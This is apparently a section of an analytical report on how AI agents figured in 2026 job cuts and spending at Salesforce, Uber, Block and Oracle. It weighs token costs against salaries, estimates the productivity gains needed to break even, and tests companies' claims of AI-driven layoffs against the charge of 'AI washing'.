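A June 2026 round of layoffs reached beyond support to the teams behind Agentforce, Marketing Cloud and MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting other systems (Sunil, 2026, *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts*).

In August Salesforce notified officials in Washington state and California of 133 more job cuts, its third round of the year, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is cutting 133 more jobs. The filings don’t mention AI*. The Washington list included software and technical-support engineers, a senior vice president of software engineering and a vice president of sustainability. Salesforce told the state that it was not relocating the jobs or contracting them out, and did not mention AI. That omission is weak evidence that AI played no part, since such notices list who will lose their jobs and when, and employers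 need not fully explain their business reasons. The job titles are better evidence, because an agent that answers help questions could have reduced the need for technical-support engineers but probably not for a vice president of sustainability.

Another round of layoffs followed in November. IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Lays Off Manager* (2026) reports that Salesforce did not disclose the size of the round, and describes a manager who lost her job just before her twelfth anniversary there. Free Press Journal's *Salesforce Layoffs Reach India* cites anonymous employee posts about severance of up to 21 weeks. If that means 21 weeks' pay, severance alone could cost the company about 40% of a dismissed employee's annual salary.

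Salesforce has mostly avoided hiring software engineers. Benioff said the company would not add any in the coming year because AI had raised their productivity by more than 30%, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026). In the company's showpiece project, engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to finish in 13 days what they had expected to take 231. The project moved 33 connections between programs to a new system, which meant rewriting many similar pieces of code that automatic tests could check. The engineers wrote the rules and reference examples first and reviewed the results. An eighteenfold speedup on such repetitive, easily tested work is compatible with the much smaller gain Benioff reported for engineers overall.

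Without the 30% gain, Salesforce might have built less software rather than hired 30% more engineers. Rallies, a stock-news site, reports that Benioff said engineering headcount had already been flat for two years, so the freeze began when coding agents were much weaker. If AI displaced anyone here, it was people who might have applied for jobs that Salesforce never advertised.

Meanwhile, Salesforce said it was adding thousands of roles in sales and professional services. Kelly (2026), in *‘We remain true to our mission’*, reports that it also plans to increase hiring in the UK, but gives no number. Benioff had complained on the podcast of having too few salespeople to keep up with demand, so selling agents to large companies apparently still takes a lot of people.

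### Total headcount

Salesforce employed more than 76,400 people in January 2025, according to Outlook Business, and roughly 80,000 in August 2026, according to Stan. The company therefore grew by about 3,600 people while it was supposedly replacing 4,000 with agents. If the support department still had 5,000 people in 2026, the rest of the company had grown by about 7,600.

Some of these people came with Informatica, which Salesforce bought in the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. Salesforce (2026) reported that revenue rose 11% to $11.3 billion in the quarter to July 2026, including $456 million from Informatica. Without Informatica, revenue would have grown by about 6%. Stan is right that these are not the layoffs of a company in distress, but slower growth in the original business is an ordinary reason to cut costs. FastForward's *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps*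 suggests another reason, pressure from activist investors, who typically buy shares in a company and push it to raise profits.

### The advertisement in the staffing story

Benioff called Salesforce "customer zero" for its own AI support agents. His claim that they let him cut 4,000 positions is also advertising for the product. Mitchell reports that when analysts asked about the claim on an earnings call, Benioff replied that Salesforce could "reduce everybody's support cost". Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, rose from $800 million in January 2026 to $1.2 billion a quarter later.

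He also had reasons to play down the job losses. Only weeks before the podcast, he had said AI would not wipe out white-collar jobs and had promised "radical augmentation" (Morgan, 2025, *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division*). Potential customers heard about the smaller headcount, while journalists who asked about the workers heard about redeployment. Neither account included a full breakdown.

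There is little outside evidence. Mitchell mentions a former employee who accused Benioff of lying and called the company's AI "not ready for primetime", but a disgruntled former employee isn't neutral either. ServiceNow, a competitor, is a more useful comparison. It reportedly kept its headcount steady although its agents handled 75% of support queries. If that is accurate, a high resolution rate doesn't necessarily lead a company to cut staff.

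Salesforce earns nothing when Help Agent fails, so it risks some money on its claims about resolution, but not much. If the tokens for a conversation cost 20 cents, for instance, a $2 price would cover them even if only 10% of conversations succeeded. The offer shows that Salesforce expects its agents to resolve more than a few cases, but not that they did the work of 4,000 people.

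## Uber: tokens bought on top of salaries

Klarna and Salesforce presented AI as a way to reduce the number of support staff they needed. Uber, the ride-hailing and food-delivery company, gave coding agents to thousands of engineers in December 2025 and kept paying their salaries. Within about four months, it had spent its whole AI budget for 2026.

### A year's budget in four months

On Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Balaji Krishnamurthy said managers had set the budget in November 2025 and underestimated how much difference AI tools could make. Stronger models came out in December, just as Uber introduced two coding agents, Claude Code and Cursor. According to Futuriom's *Enterprise AI Profile* (2026), the share of Uber's developers using agents rose from 32% in February to 84% in March.

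Uber had encouraged this. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes internal leaderboards that ranked engineers by their use of the tools, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". An engineer could climb the ranking by running agents on work that didn't need them. *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (Bratton) reports that in April the chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said he was "back to the drawing board".

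Uber hasn't published the size of the budget, but we can estimate a rough range. Orosa, in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*, puts the number of engineers at about 5,000 and a heavy user's token spending at $2,000 a month. The bill would be $120 million a year if every engineer spent that much, or $30 million if each spent $500 a month. Uber spent $3.4 billion on research and development in 2025, so even the higher figure is about 3.5% of that. But Uber used up twelve months' money in four, so it must have spent at three times the planned rate.

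Uber's payroll was rising too. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the company's research and development spending reached $951 million in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 17% more than a year earlier. Tokens at $2,000 per engineer per month would explain only about a fifth of that increase of about $138 million. Uber told investors that it had increased its spending on technology staff.

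### The cap and the gain that would pay for it

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. Lung (2026) reports in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* that employees could track their spending on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the limit.

The software developer Simon Willison calculated that an engineer who reached the cap on two tools would cost Uber $36,000 a year in tokens. That is about 11% of $330,000, the median pay package of Uber's US software engineers on the salary site Levels.fyi (Willison, 2026).

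The loaded cost is higher than the pay package. Multiplying the package by 1.28, the ratio for managers and professionals in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, would give about $422,000. That is probably too high, because the package already includes stock, and health insurance doesn't cost more for someone with a higher salary. At an assumed loaded cost of $375,000, tokens at the cap add 9.6% to that cost.

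Let L be an engineer's loaded cost, T the yearly token bill and g the gain in output. The engineer now costs L + T and produces 1 + g times as much, so each unit of work gets cheaper if

(L + T) / (1 + g) < L

which simplifies to g > T / L. The gain needed is the token bill's share of the loaded cost:

| Loaded cost per year | $500 a month in tokens | One tool at the cap | Two tools at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
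| $375,000 (US engineer) | 1.6% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| $150,000 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| $65,600 (average US office worker) | 9.1% | 27.4% | 54.9% |

For the US engineer, 9.6% is a little under four extra hours of work a week. Agents help more with some tasks than others, and if they help only with tasks that fill 40% of the week, the engineer has to finish those tasks in about 22% less time. The same token bill is much harder to justify for someone on an ordinary office salary.

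A 9.6% gain makes the extra spending worthwhile only if Uber wants the extra work. To get the same output for less money, it would have to do the work of 100 engineers with 91 or fewer.

### What managers said about output

On the May earnings call, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said each engineer was submitting more code changes and autonomous agents were producing about 10% of the code Uber committed. He argued that slower headcount growth in exchange for more AI would be well worth it if each person's throughput rose by at least 20%.

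Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, was more doubtful. He said in a podcast interview that month that it was very hard to connect the usage statistics to, say, 25% more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," Angelo quotes him as saying. He added that the spending becomes harder to justify without such a link.

Macdonald said only that he couldn't see a 25% gain, which is more than twice the gain Uber needs at the cap. A real gain of 10% in engineering could easily go unnoticed in a list of new features, since the number of features also depends on designers, managers and how much of the work is maintenance. Khosrowshahi's figures don't settle the matter either, because they count code rather than useful results.

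*Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that by August, agents accounted for more than 70% of the code changes submitted at Uber. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% from May, because it includes changes made with agents that engineers run on their own computers, while the May figure covered only code that agents wrote autonomously.

InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that at other companies the developers who use AI most are about twice as productive but use ten times the resources, according to the analytics firm Jellyfish. They therefore use five times as many tokens per unit of output. But suppose a light user spends $200 a month on tokens, a heavy user spends $2,000, and each costs another $31,250 a month to employ. The heavy user then produces each unit of work for about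 half the total cost, because the salary is so much larger than the token bill. AI may not cause all of the productivity gain, since developers who are already productive may use more of it, and code output is an imperfect measure of value. Another firm, Faros AI, found that the number of errors in developers' code rose along with their productivity.

### More requests for a stable bill

Uber's employees made 9.4 times as many agent requests per week in August as in February, yet total AI spending had been roughly stable since April. Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, breaks the bill into six factors:

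total spend = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn is one user instruction and everything the agent does in response, and a request is one run of the model. Uber wanted more users and sessions, so it looked for savings in the other factors.

Uber lowered its average price per token by moving simpler work to cheaper models. Helper agents now use a weaker model by default, while the main model divides up the work and checks it. Uber also compared ten configurations of its automatic code reviewer on real code changes with known bugs, and switched to a model that was cheaper and more accurate.

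Other changes shortened the prompts. Uber's software condenses a conversation once it reaches 400,000 tokens, even if the model could handle a million. Descriptions of over 100 installed tools used to add 50,000–70,000 tokens to every request, so agents now look up a tool only when they need it.

Uber also keeps engineers' prompts in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes. For the models it uses, storing text for an hour costs twice the normal input price, storing it for five minutes costs 1.25 times, and rereading it costs a tenth. If an engineer sends five requests with ten-minute breaks between them, the five-minute cache expires every time, and the shared text costs 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 times the normal price of processing it once. With the one-hour cache, it costs 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4 times. Without breaks, the five-minute cache is cheaper, at 1.65 times, so Uber still uses it for helper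 agents.

Finally, Uber built an index of its code, data and documents so that agents spend less time searching. In one test, an agent with the index found the right data table in 38 seconds. The same model without it searched for 20 minutes and wrongly concluded that the data was unavailable.

With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. That saving alone would allow about 1.5 times as many requests for the same money, so much of the growth must have come before April or gone to cheaper models. By August, Uber had also replaced the separate limits with one spending tier across interactive coding tools, and a manager can approve a higher tier. Engineers see a running cost and get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending.

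### Slower hiring and 3,300 job cuts

In Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Krishnamurthy said AI was allowing the company to hire more slowly than it had planned for the year. On the call he described this as a trade between AI spending and additional headcount. Uber did not say how many planned hires it had given up. At $375,000 per engineer, a token bill of $30–120 million equals the cost of 80 to 320 engineers. Uber could have covered that bill by leaving that many vacancies unfilled, without laying anyone off, and its headcount could still have grown.

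In September Uber announced that it would cut about 10% of its staff, or roughly 3,300 people. In his memo to employees, *Building a simpler, faster Uber*, Khosrowshahi (2026) blamed layers of management and too much coordination between teams, and did not mention AI. Uber had reduced management and coordination work, which coding agents don't do, by nearly halving the number of "micro-teams", in which a manager has only one or two reports, and combining three delivery teams.

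The following week he told an investor conference that AI had partly led to "real tailwinds as it relates to productivity". *Uber’s CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he planned to spend the savings on lower prices, better selection and growth. *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the cuts with Uber's plans for robotaxis.

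Uber's token bill is too small to explain the cuts. If the 3,300 people cost an average of $150,000 a year, Uber will save about $495 million a year, four times the highest estimate of the bill. The bill had also been stable for months. AI may have helped the remaining staff cope, but the evidence for an ordinary reorganisation is much stronger.

### AI spending per employee elsewhere

Most firms spend very little on AI compared with Uber. The median firm spends about $11 per employee, presumably per month, according to Ramp data on more than 70,000 businesses cited by the recruiting-industry site ERE. The top 1% spend about $7,500 a month, up from under $600 in mid-2023. Technology start-ups are probably overrepresented among Ramp's customers, so the true median may be even lower.

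| Group | AI spending per person per year |
|---|---|
| Median firm in Ramp's data | $132 |
| Uber engineer at the cap on two tools | $36,000 |
| Top 1% of firms in Ramp's data | $90,000 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, at list prices | $552,000 |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), which put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day. The yearly figure assumes 230 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its actual cost is lower, although it may lose sales if customers would have bought the same computing power.

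OpenAI also reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose a researcher costs $300 an hour and an average task takes three hours. Each attempt saves an average of $414 of the researcher's time, so six attempts a day would cover $2,400 in tokens, before the cost of review. Six attempts a day is plausible for a researcher who runs many agents at once, but it would make no sense for an insurer to give its claims handlers the same budget.

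Axios reported that an Nvidia vice president said his team spends more on AI than on pay. ERE reports that Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, also spends more on AI than on employee salaries. That comparison is a little misleading because Mercor mostly pays its experts as contractors. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Swedish software engineer told the New York Times he probably spends more than his salary on Claude.

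*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

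If that engineer cost $375,000 a year, three and a half months of his time cost about $109,000, slightly less than the tokens. Together they cost about $230,000, plus whatever time the rest of the team spent. A team of five working for a year would have cost almost $1.9 million. The saving is based on the engineer's own estimate, and GitHub has an interest in a large figure because it sells coding agents. Agents are also unusually well suited to rewriting software, because developers can test the new program against the old one. GitHub might never have started the project at the old price. If so, it gained better software but didn't save $1.9 million in salaries.

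### Paying for AI out of pay rises

In January 2026, Teradata, a software company with 5,100 employees, told staff that they would get no annual raises, which are usually 2% to 4%, because it was moving that money to AI. If the average salary is $100,000, this saves about $2,000–4,000 per employee in the first year, or $10–20 million in total. With inflation at 3.8%, staff took a pay cut in real terms. The loss continues after 2026 because later raises will start from a lower salary.

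*A CEO denied raises to spend money on AI instead* (Munis, 2026) reports that TTEC, a customer service company, similarly stopped matching its US employees' retirement contributions until the end of 2026. Both firms cut spending on employees to fund AI, but neither claimed that agents had taken over their work. Teradata is also spending the money on AI products for its customers, so only part of it buys tokens for staff.

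Companies that withhold raises avoid paying severance, but the policy affects everyone equally, and the employees with the best offers elsewhere are the most likely to leave. Stacie Haller, an adviser at the job site Resume Builder, thinks some companies may want this attrition.

### The case against caps

Other companies also tried to control token spending in 2026. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T capped employees' AI use and that Amazon dropped its usage leaderboard. The consulting firm Accenture began paying $29 a month per person for Claude from central funds and charging anything above that to a project, though it denies having set a firm limit.

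In *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen (2026) and the executive Joe Mohen argue that such rationing is a mistake. They say a company that overspends can recover the next quarter, but one that falls behind may not recover. They think managers should ask what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, instead of how many tokens each employee may use. This measure is close to the cost per accepted result.

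Their main example is a company that was about to hire several entry-level marketing people at around $60,000 each, but instead hired one person at a considerably higher salary. That person uses AI to design marketing material and build software that analyses customers' operations, which the authors say the whole group could not have done. The company dismissed nobody, because the jobs were still vacant.

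The saving depends on the number of planned posts and the new salary, neither of which is reported. Suppose the company planned to hire three people but hired one at $120,000 instead. At a multiplier of 1.31, the three would have cost about $236,000 a year and the one costs $157,000. That leaves $79,000 a year for tokens, or about $6,550 a month. If the company had planned only two posts, it would save nothing on payroll, and all token spending would be an extra cost.

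They also report that three employees who had never built a website made one in three days with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens, after an agency had quoted $60,000. The employees' nine days of combined work would cost about $2,600 at ordinary office pay, so the saving is large even if the site needs repairs later. But they report successes they chose themselves and don't count the projects that failed.

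Their argument is strongest for the few people who use agents heavily. They estimate that an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses only about $6 of tokens a month, so a $1,500 cap would not affect them. The cap would have greatly affected GitHub, whose $120,000 over three and a half months works out to about $34,000 a month, more than eleven times Uber's limit for two tools.

Doing without limits has gone badly too. InternetUA mentions an unnamed company that received a $500 million bill for Claude because its managers had forgotten to set any. *'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon, but other reports don't name it. Uber's default limit, which can be raised quickly, takes managers some time to administer but would catch a runaway bill long before it reached millions. This works less well when there are many requests. Accenture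 has said that some of its systems receive hundreds of requests a day to lift individual limits.

### If suppliers raise their prices

Companies of Uber's size can no longer buy the subsidised plans that Anthropic and OpenAI offer individuals. On those plans, Willison paid each provider $100 a month for about $1,000 of tokens. Anthropic has also moved from flat fees to charging by use, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he expects people to buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity.

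ERE predicts that token prices will rise sharply. It cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, and concludes that customers pay less than the tokens cost to develop and deliver. But that total includes the cost of research and training future models, which doesn't grow with each token sold, so OpenAI could lose money overall and still sell every token for more than it costs to deliver.

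A rough stress test is to multiply prices by about 2.6 (34 / 13), which would have covered all of OpenAI's costs in 2025 if its customers had bought just as much. An Uber engineer's $36,000 of tokens would then cost about $94,000, and the gain needed to cover them would rise from 9.6% to 25%, the gain that Macdonald could not see in new features. GitHub's tokens would have cost about $314,000, still far less than a team's salaries for a year.

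Anthropic had raised prices by April 2026, according to Landymore, but an increase as large as 2.6 times is unlikely while customers can switch suppliers. Uber built its automated agents to run on any supplier's model, including open-weight models, which other companies can also host. In Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases*, Krishnamurthy says Uber has already moved some tasks to these and other cheaper models. The research firm Gartner expects suppliers' costs to fall by 90% by 2030 but doesn't expect suppliers to pass on the whole saving.

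A rise in token prices is more dangerous for a firm that has dismissed the people who used to do the work. If tokens became too expensive, Uber could lower its engineers' limits the same day and still have the engineers. A firm that had replaced its engineers would have to pay the higher price or spend months hiring and training new staff.

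## Block and Oracle: large cuts and what AI had to do with them

Block and Oracle both linked large job cuts in 2026 to AI, unlike Uber, which bought tokens on top of its salaries and did not mention AI in the memo announcing its cuts. Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, dismissed more than 4,000 people. Its chief executive said it made the cuts because AI tools let a much smaller company do the work. Oracle, which sells business software and rents out computing capacity, shrank by 21,000 people in a year when it borrowed tens of billions of dollars, mainly to build data centres. A company can cut payroll to help pay for data centres without automating anyone's work.

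### The argument for a smaller Block

Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, announced on February 26, 2026 that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. He wrote in a letter to shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (quoted in Kurtenbach, 2026). In a note to employees, he said that the business was strong and that the tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", made a new way of working possible (quoted in FOX 13, *Block layoffs*, 2026).

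Flatter teams are a separate reason for the cut, since companies were removing layers of management long before they had AI agents. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that Dorsey also blamed a chain of command that slowed down information, and described a model with fewer bosses. AI may still have a part in the flatter teams. Block's staff work remotely, so the company has written records of its decisions, designs and code, and Dorsey argues that AI can learn from them and act on them. AI might then do some of the work of passing information up and down the company. But a company can also reduce its managers without AI by giving each remaining one more people to manage.

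In a filing that Boardroom Alpha (2026) reproduces, Block estimated that the cut would cost $450–500 million. By the end of September it had recorded about $495 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That is about $124,000 for each of 4,000 people, more than eight times the $15,000 per dismissal assumed in the earlier examples. More than a fifth of the total was share-based pay.

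Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that Block expects to save $800–900 million a year. Baller Alert is an entertainment site that takes much of its story from Business Insider, so this estimate is less reliable than the figure for the charge. If the estimate is right, Block saves $200,000–225,000 a year for each job cut and recovers the charge in about seven months.

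### Four rounds of cuts in three years

Block had about 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that the company had grown far faster than its business and revenue. Baller Alert and Outlook Business give the rounds of cuts that followed and the reasons for them:

| Date | Jobs cut | Reason Block gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 1,000 | Staff had outgrown the business |
| March 2025 | 931 | Performance (460), strategy (391), fewer managers (80) |
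| February 2026 | More than 4,000 | AI tools, with smaller and flatter teams |
| November 2026 | Not disclosed | Better tools for routine tasks, changed responsibilities |

Weeks before the February announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that up to 10% of Block's staff could lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. If Block would have made those cuts even without Dorsey's argument about AI, they could account for as many as 1,000 of the 4,000 jobs.

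Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer, told Fortune (2026) that she didn't think the cut was "about bloat". Block's gross profit, which is revenue minus direct costs, had risen from about $750,000 per employee in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets. Most of the 2026 increase would come from having fewer employees, since Block's 2025 gross profit of $10.4 billion divided among 6,000 people is already $1.7 million each. The rise before the cut is better evidence for Ahuja's claim, because it suggests that Block had already corrected much of its overhiring.

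Block's leaders considered a series of smaller cuts but chose a single large one. Dorsey wrote that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. Block nevertheless told more employees in November that it was cutting their jobs.

### Who does the work now

The best evidence comes from engineering. PYMNTS's *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M* reports that Block's developers had become more than 40% faster between September and the announcement in February. In the first-quarter shareholder letter in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), Dorsey wrote that production code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5 times between January and mid-April. Builderbot, an internal agent, was making 15% of those changes almost alone, and people only decided whether to release them. Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes. Faults after a change were down more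 than 70% from a year earlier, which Block attributed to both AI and a general push for reliability.

The number of changes per engineer overstates the gain in output, because Block had fewer engineers by April. If it dismissed 40% of them, changes per engineer would have risen about 1.7-fold even if the total had stayed the same, and a 2.5-fold rise means the total grew by half. That is still a large gain if the changes were as substantial as before. Block's figures don't show whether they were, and agents make it easy to submit many small changes.

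Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other companies could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). He has since begun selling the tools. 商傳媒 describes Builderlab, a platform where other companies' staff can work alongside AI agents, and quotes Dorsey as saying that the opportunity is far bigger than Block itself. Like Salesforce's Marc Benioff, he therefore has a commercial reason to present his own layoffs as a success for AI.

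Block spent $636 million on product development in the third quarter, 11% less than a year earlier. At that rate, it would save about $315 million a year, a little over a third of the savings it reportedly expects. Higher software and cloud costs, which Block mentioned in the first quarter, probably offset part of the payroll savings. Even so, much of the savings must be coming from departments other than engineering, such as customer support and administration, and Block has published far less about what AI agents do there.

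24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes a 92% rise in Block's third-quarter adjusted operating income, to $923 million, almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. That probably understates the effect of the job cuts, since savings of $800–900 million a year come to $200–225 million a quarter, about half of the $443 million increase. But gross profit also grew by about $580 million, and Shaju and Srivastava's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026) credits Cash App and steady consumer spending. A lender can double its loans without doubling its staff, so Block's growth does not prove that AI agents took over the work of the people who left.

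Fortune (2026) describes a woman whom Block hired to build AI and dismissed weeks later. An AI agent is unlikely to have taken over her job so soon after Block decided to fill it. In her case, at least, management seems to have changed its plans for the organisation rather than automated her work.

The November cuts fell on customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. According to Baller Alert, the notice to staff referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI, and Block declined to comment. If those tools are agents, they took over some of the routine work only after February, and these cuts would be better evidence that AI displaced workers than the much larger round before them.

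### Oracle's payroll and its data centres

Oracle gave a vaguer reason. Daily Sabah's *Oracle workforce down by 21,000 in year amid AI-led restructuring* quotes the company's statement in its annual report that its adoption and deployment of AI "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Oracle also listed management changes, product transitions, performance issues, strategic shifts and acquisitions as reasons. The list does not show how many of the 21,000 jobs were lost for each reason.

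The figures that people quote about Oracle come from sources of very different quality.

| Figure | Amount | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, May 2025 and May 2026 | 162,000 and 141,000 | Oracle |
| Severance and other exit costs, fiscal 2026 | $1.84 billion, up from $374 million | Oracle |
| Capital spending, fiscal 2026 | $55.7 billion, up from $21.2 billion | Oracle |
| Free cash flow, fiscal 2026 | −$23.7 billion | Oracle |
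| Debt and shares sold, fiscal 2026 | $43 billion and $5 billion | Oracle |
| People dismissed | 20,000 to 30,000 | Press |
| Cash freed by cutting 20,000 to 30,000 people | $8–10 billion | Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen |
| Cloud contract with OpenAI | $300 billion over five years | Press |

Cyprus Mail (2026) reports Oracle's headcount and severance costs, The Next Web (2026) its capital spending and cash flow, and Oracle (2026) the money it raised. Oracle's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) was negative because the company paid out far more than it took in. The press estimate of dismissals doesn't necessarily conflict with Oracle's own number, since the company could have reached its net fall of 21,000 by dismissing 30,000 people and hiring 9,000.

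Money has no label, so the accounts can't show which salary paid for which chip. The timing fits, though. By March 2026 Oracle had disclosed a restructuring plan costing up to $1.6 billion, Fortune (2026) reports, and was also raising money for its data centres. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Could Axe 30,000 Jobs as AI Data Centre Costs Surge* (2026) cites TD Cowen's finding that several US banks had pulled back from financing these projects, which roughly doubled Oracle's borrowing costs. A company in that position needs cash from inside the business. Constellation Research put it bluntly: Oracle was "clearly choosing GPUs over people". (GPUs are the chips that run AI models.)

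Payroll savings can't have paid for much of Oracle's capital spending. If each of the 21,000 people cost an assumed $150,000 a year, Oracle would save $3.15 billion a year, enough for about three weeks of capital spending at the 2026 rate. TD Cowen's estimate implies a saving of $333,000–400,000 per person, which seems high for a global workforce, but even that would cover less than two months of spending. Oracle also made many of the cuts after February, so few of the savings arrived before the fiscal year ended in May.

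The $3.15 billion that Oracle saved on salaries by cutting jobs was too little to buy its data centres, but it may be enough to cover the interest on a year's borrowing. Oracle borrowed $43 billion in fiscal 2026, which would cost about $2.6 billion a year in interest at an assumed rate of 6%.

### Why this is a different exchange

An insurer that replaces claims handlers with AI agents pays for the same work in a different way. Oracle stopped paying for, say, software sales or support staff and bought computing equipment that it rents to other companies. The equipment doesn't have to do the work those employees did, so Oracle could have cut the same jobs to pay for warehouses.

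Oracle owns the servers it bought, so it can rent them to another customer if the first one leaves, or sell them. A firm can't do either with tokens it has used. Owning servers also helps Oracle borrow, because lenders can seize them but, as in Hart and Moore's theory, can't make staff stay.

Accounting makes the exchange look better at first. Suppose a company moves $3 billion a year from salaries to chips that last five years. Its cash spending stays the same, but it deducts salaries from profit immediately and spreads the cost of the chips over their life. In the first year it deducts only $600 million for chips, so its profit is $2.4 billion higher. The gain shrinks each year as deductions for earlier purchases add up, and it disappears in the fifth year. A firm that replaces salaries with a token bill gets no such gain, because it deducts the tokens immediately too.

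Oracle's quarterly infrastructure revenue rose 84% to $4.9 billion, Fortune (2026) reports. But its reported contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and Oracle will still owe its lenders if OpenAI can't pay the rent.

The Next Web reports that Oracle largely spared its cloud infrastructure and AI teams, and expanded some of them. This supports the view that Oracle was moving money towards a growing business. The same article says that automated systems supervised by three senior architects reportedly took over the work of a unit of 47 database administrators in Austin. That would be displacement, but The Next Web took the story from Time and could not confirm it from Oracle's disclosures, and the 47 are about 0.2% of the 21,000.

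Constellation Research also suggests that Oracle may have been cutting staff it gained by buying the health-records company Cerner for $28.3 billion in 2022, an explanation that has little to do with AI. Companies often make such cuts after an acquisition, though usually sooner than four years later.

Block does not fit this pattern, because the savings from its layoffs did not pay for data centres. The company spent $31 million on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier, and $636 million on share buybacks.

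### The dispute over "AI washing"

Critics accuse companies of "AI washing" when they blame AI for cuts made for other reasons. Layoff counts that rely on employers' stated reasons could therefore overstate AI's role.

Block's history makes the accusation plausible. Dorsey admitted to overhiring in 2023, and in 2025 the company cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Block was already preparing more cuts when he announced that AI had changed everything. Its shares then rose 24% in after-hours trading, according to PYMNTS. An executive explaining a third round of layoffs has good reason to emphasize AI rather than past mistakes.

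Critics can also point out that Block cut jobs based on a forecast. Ahuja told Fortune that a single restructuring would align the company with where she and Dorsey believe the world is heading. The people who lost their jobs were still doing work that others then had to take over or drop.

Defenders of Block can answer that overhiring in 2023 doesn't explain why the company needed only 6,000 people in 2026, since it had already shrunk by more than a fifth from its peak. Its gross profit grew 24% in the last quarter of 2025, and a company growing that fast is under less pressure than most to find an excuse for layoffs. The timing also fits a real change in the technology, because much stronger coding models had come out in December, when Uber's spending also took off.

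The rise in Block's share price doesn't show whether investors believed the story about AI. Block paid an average of about $59 a share when it bought back stock that quarter, which values the company at roughly $35 billion. A 20% rise is then worth about $7 billion, or around eight years of the projected savings. Investors might have paid that much for a lasting saving from any cause, and Block announced strong results on the same day. Its shares also rose 15.3% on November 4, the day it told more staff that they were losing their jobs, but it had published good results the evening before. SmartArena's *Block* (2026) warns against tying the rise to any one event.

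Cutting jobs before AI has taken over the work can also be rational. A Block employee costs about $210,000 a year, judging by the projected savings, so keeping one for a three-month trial of an agent costs about $53,000. A mistaken dismissal wastes the $124,000 separation cost plus perhaps $40,000 to find and train a replacement. Ignoring any damage to the business, Block should have waited only if it expected at least about a third of the dismissals to be mistakes. A manager who is fairly confident in the technology would therefore cut first. AI is then a cause of the layoffs, even though no agent has yet done the work.

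The reply rebuts the claim that AI was merely an excuse, at least for Block's engineers, but it doesn't show that agents now do the work of 4,000 people. The cut was probably part ordinary downsizing, part a bet on better tools, and part the removal of jobs whose work agents had already taken over, most likely in software.

AI was also a cause of Oracle's job cuts, because the company would probably have kept more people if it hadn't been building data centres. But critics can fairly say that it is misleading to present a shortage of cash as a gain in efficiency. Oracle's annual report mentions adopting AI "across its operations", which suggests automation, and readers could easily assume that automation accounts for most of the 21,000 jobs cut.

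### Three tests for an outsider

Outsiders can't observe managers' motives, but three questions distinguish most cases of AI displacement from other job cuts: whether agents handled the work before the cut, whether token spending rose as jobs were cut, and whether the company refilled the posts.

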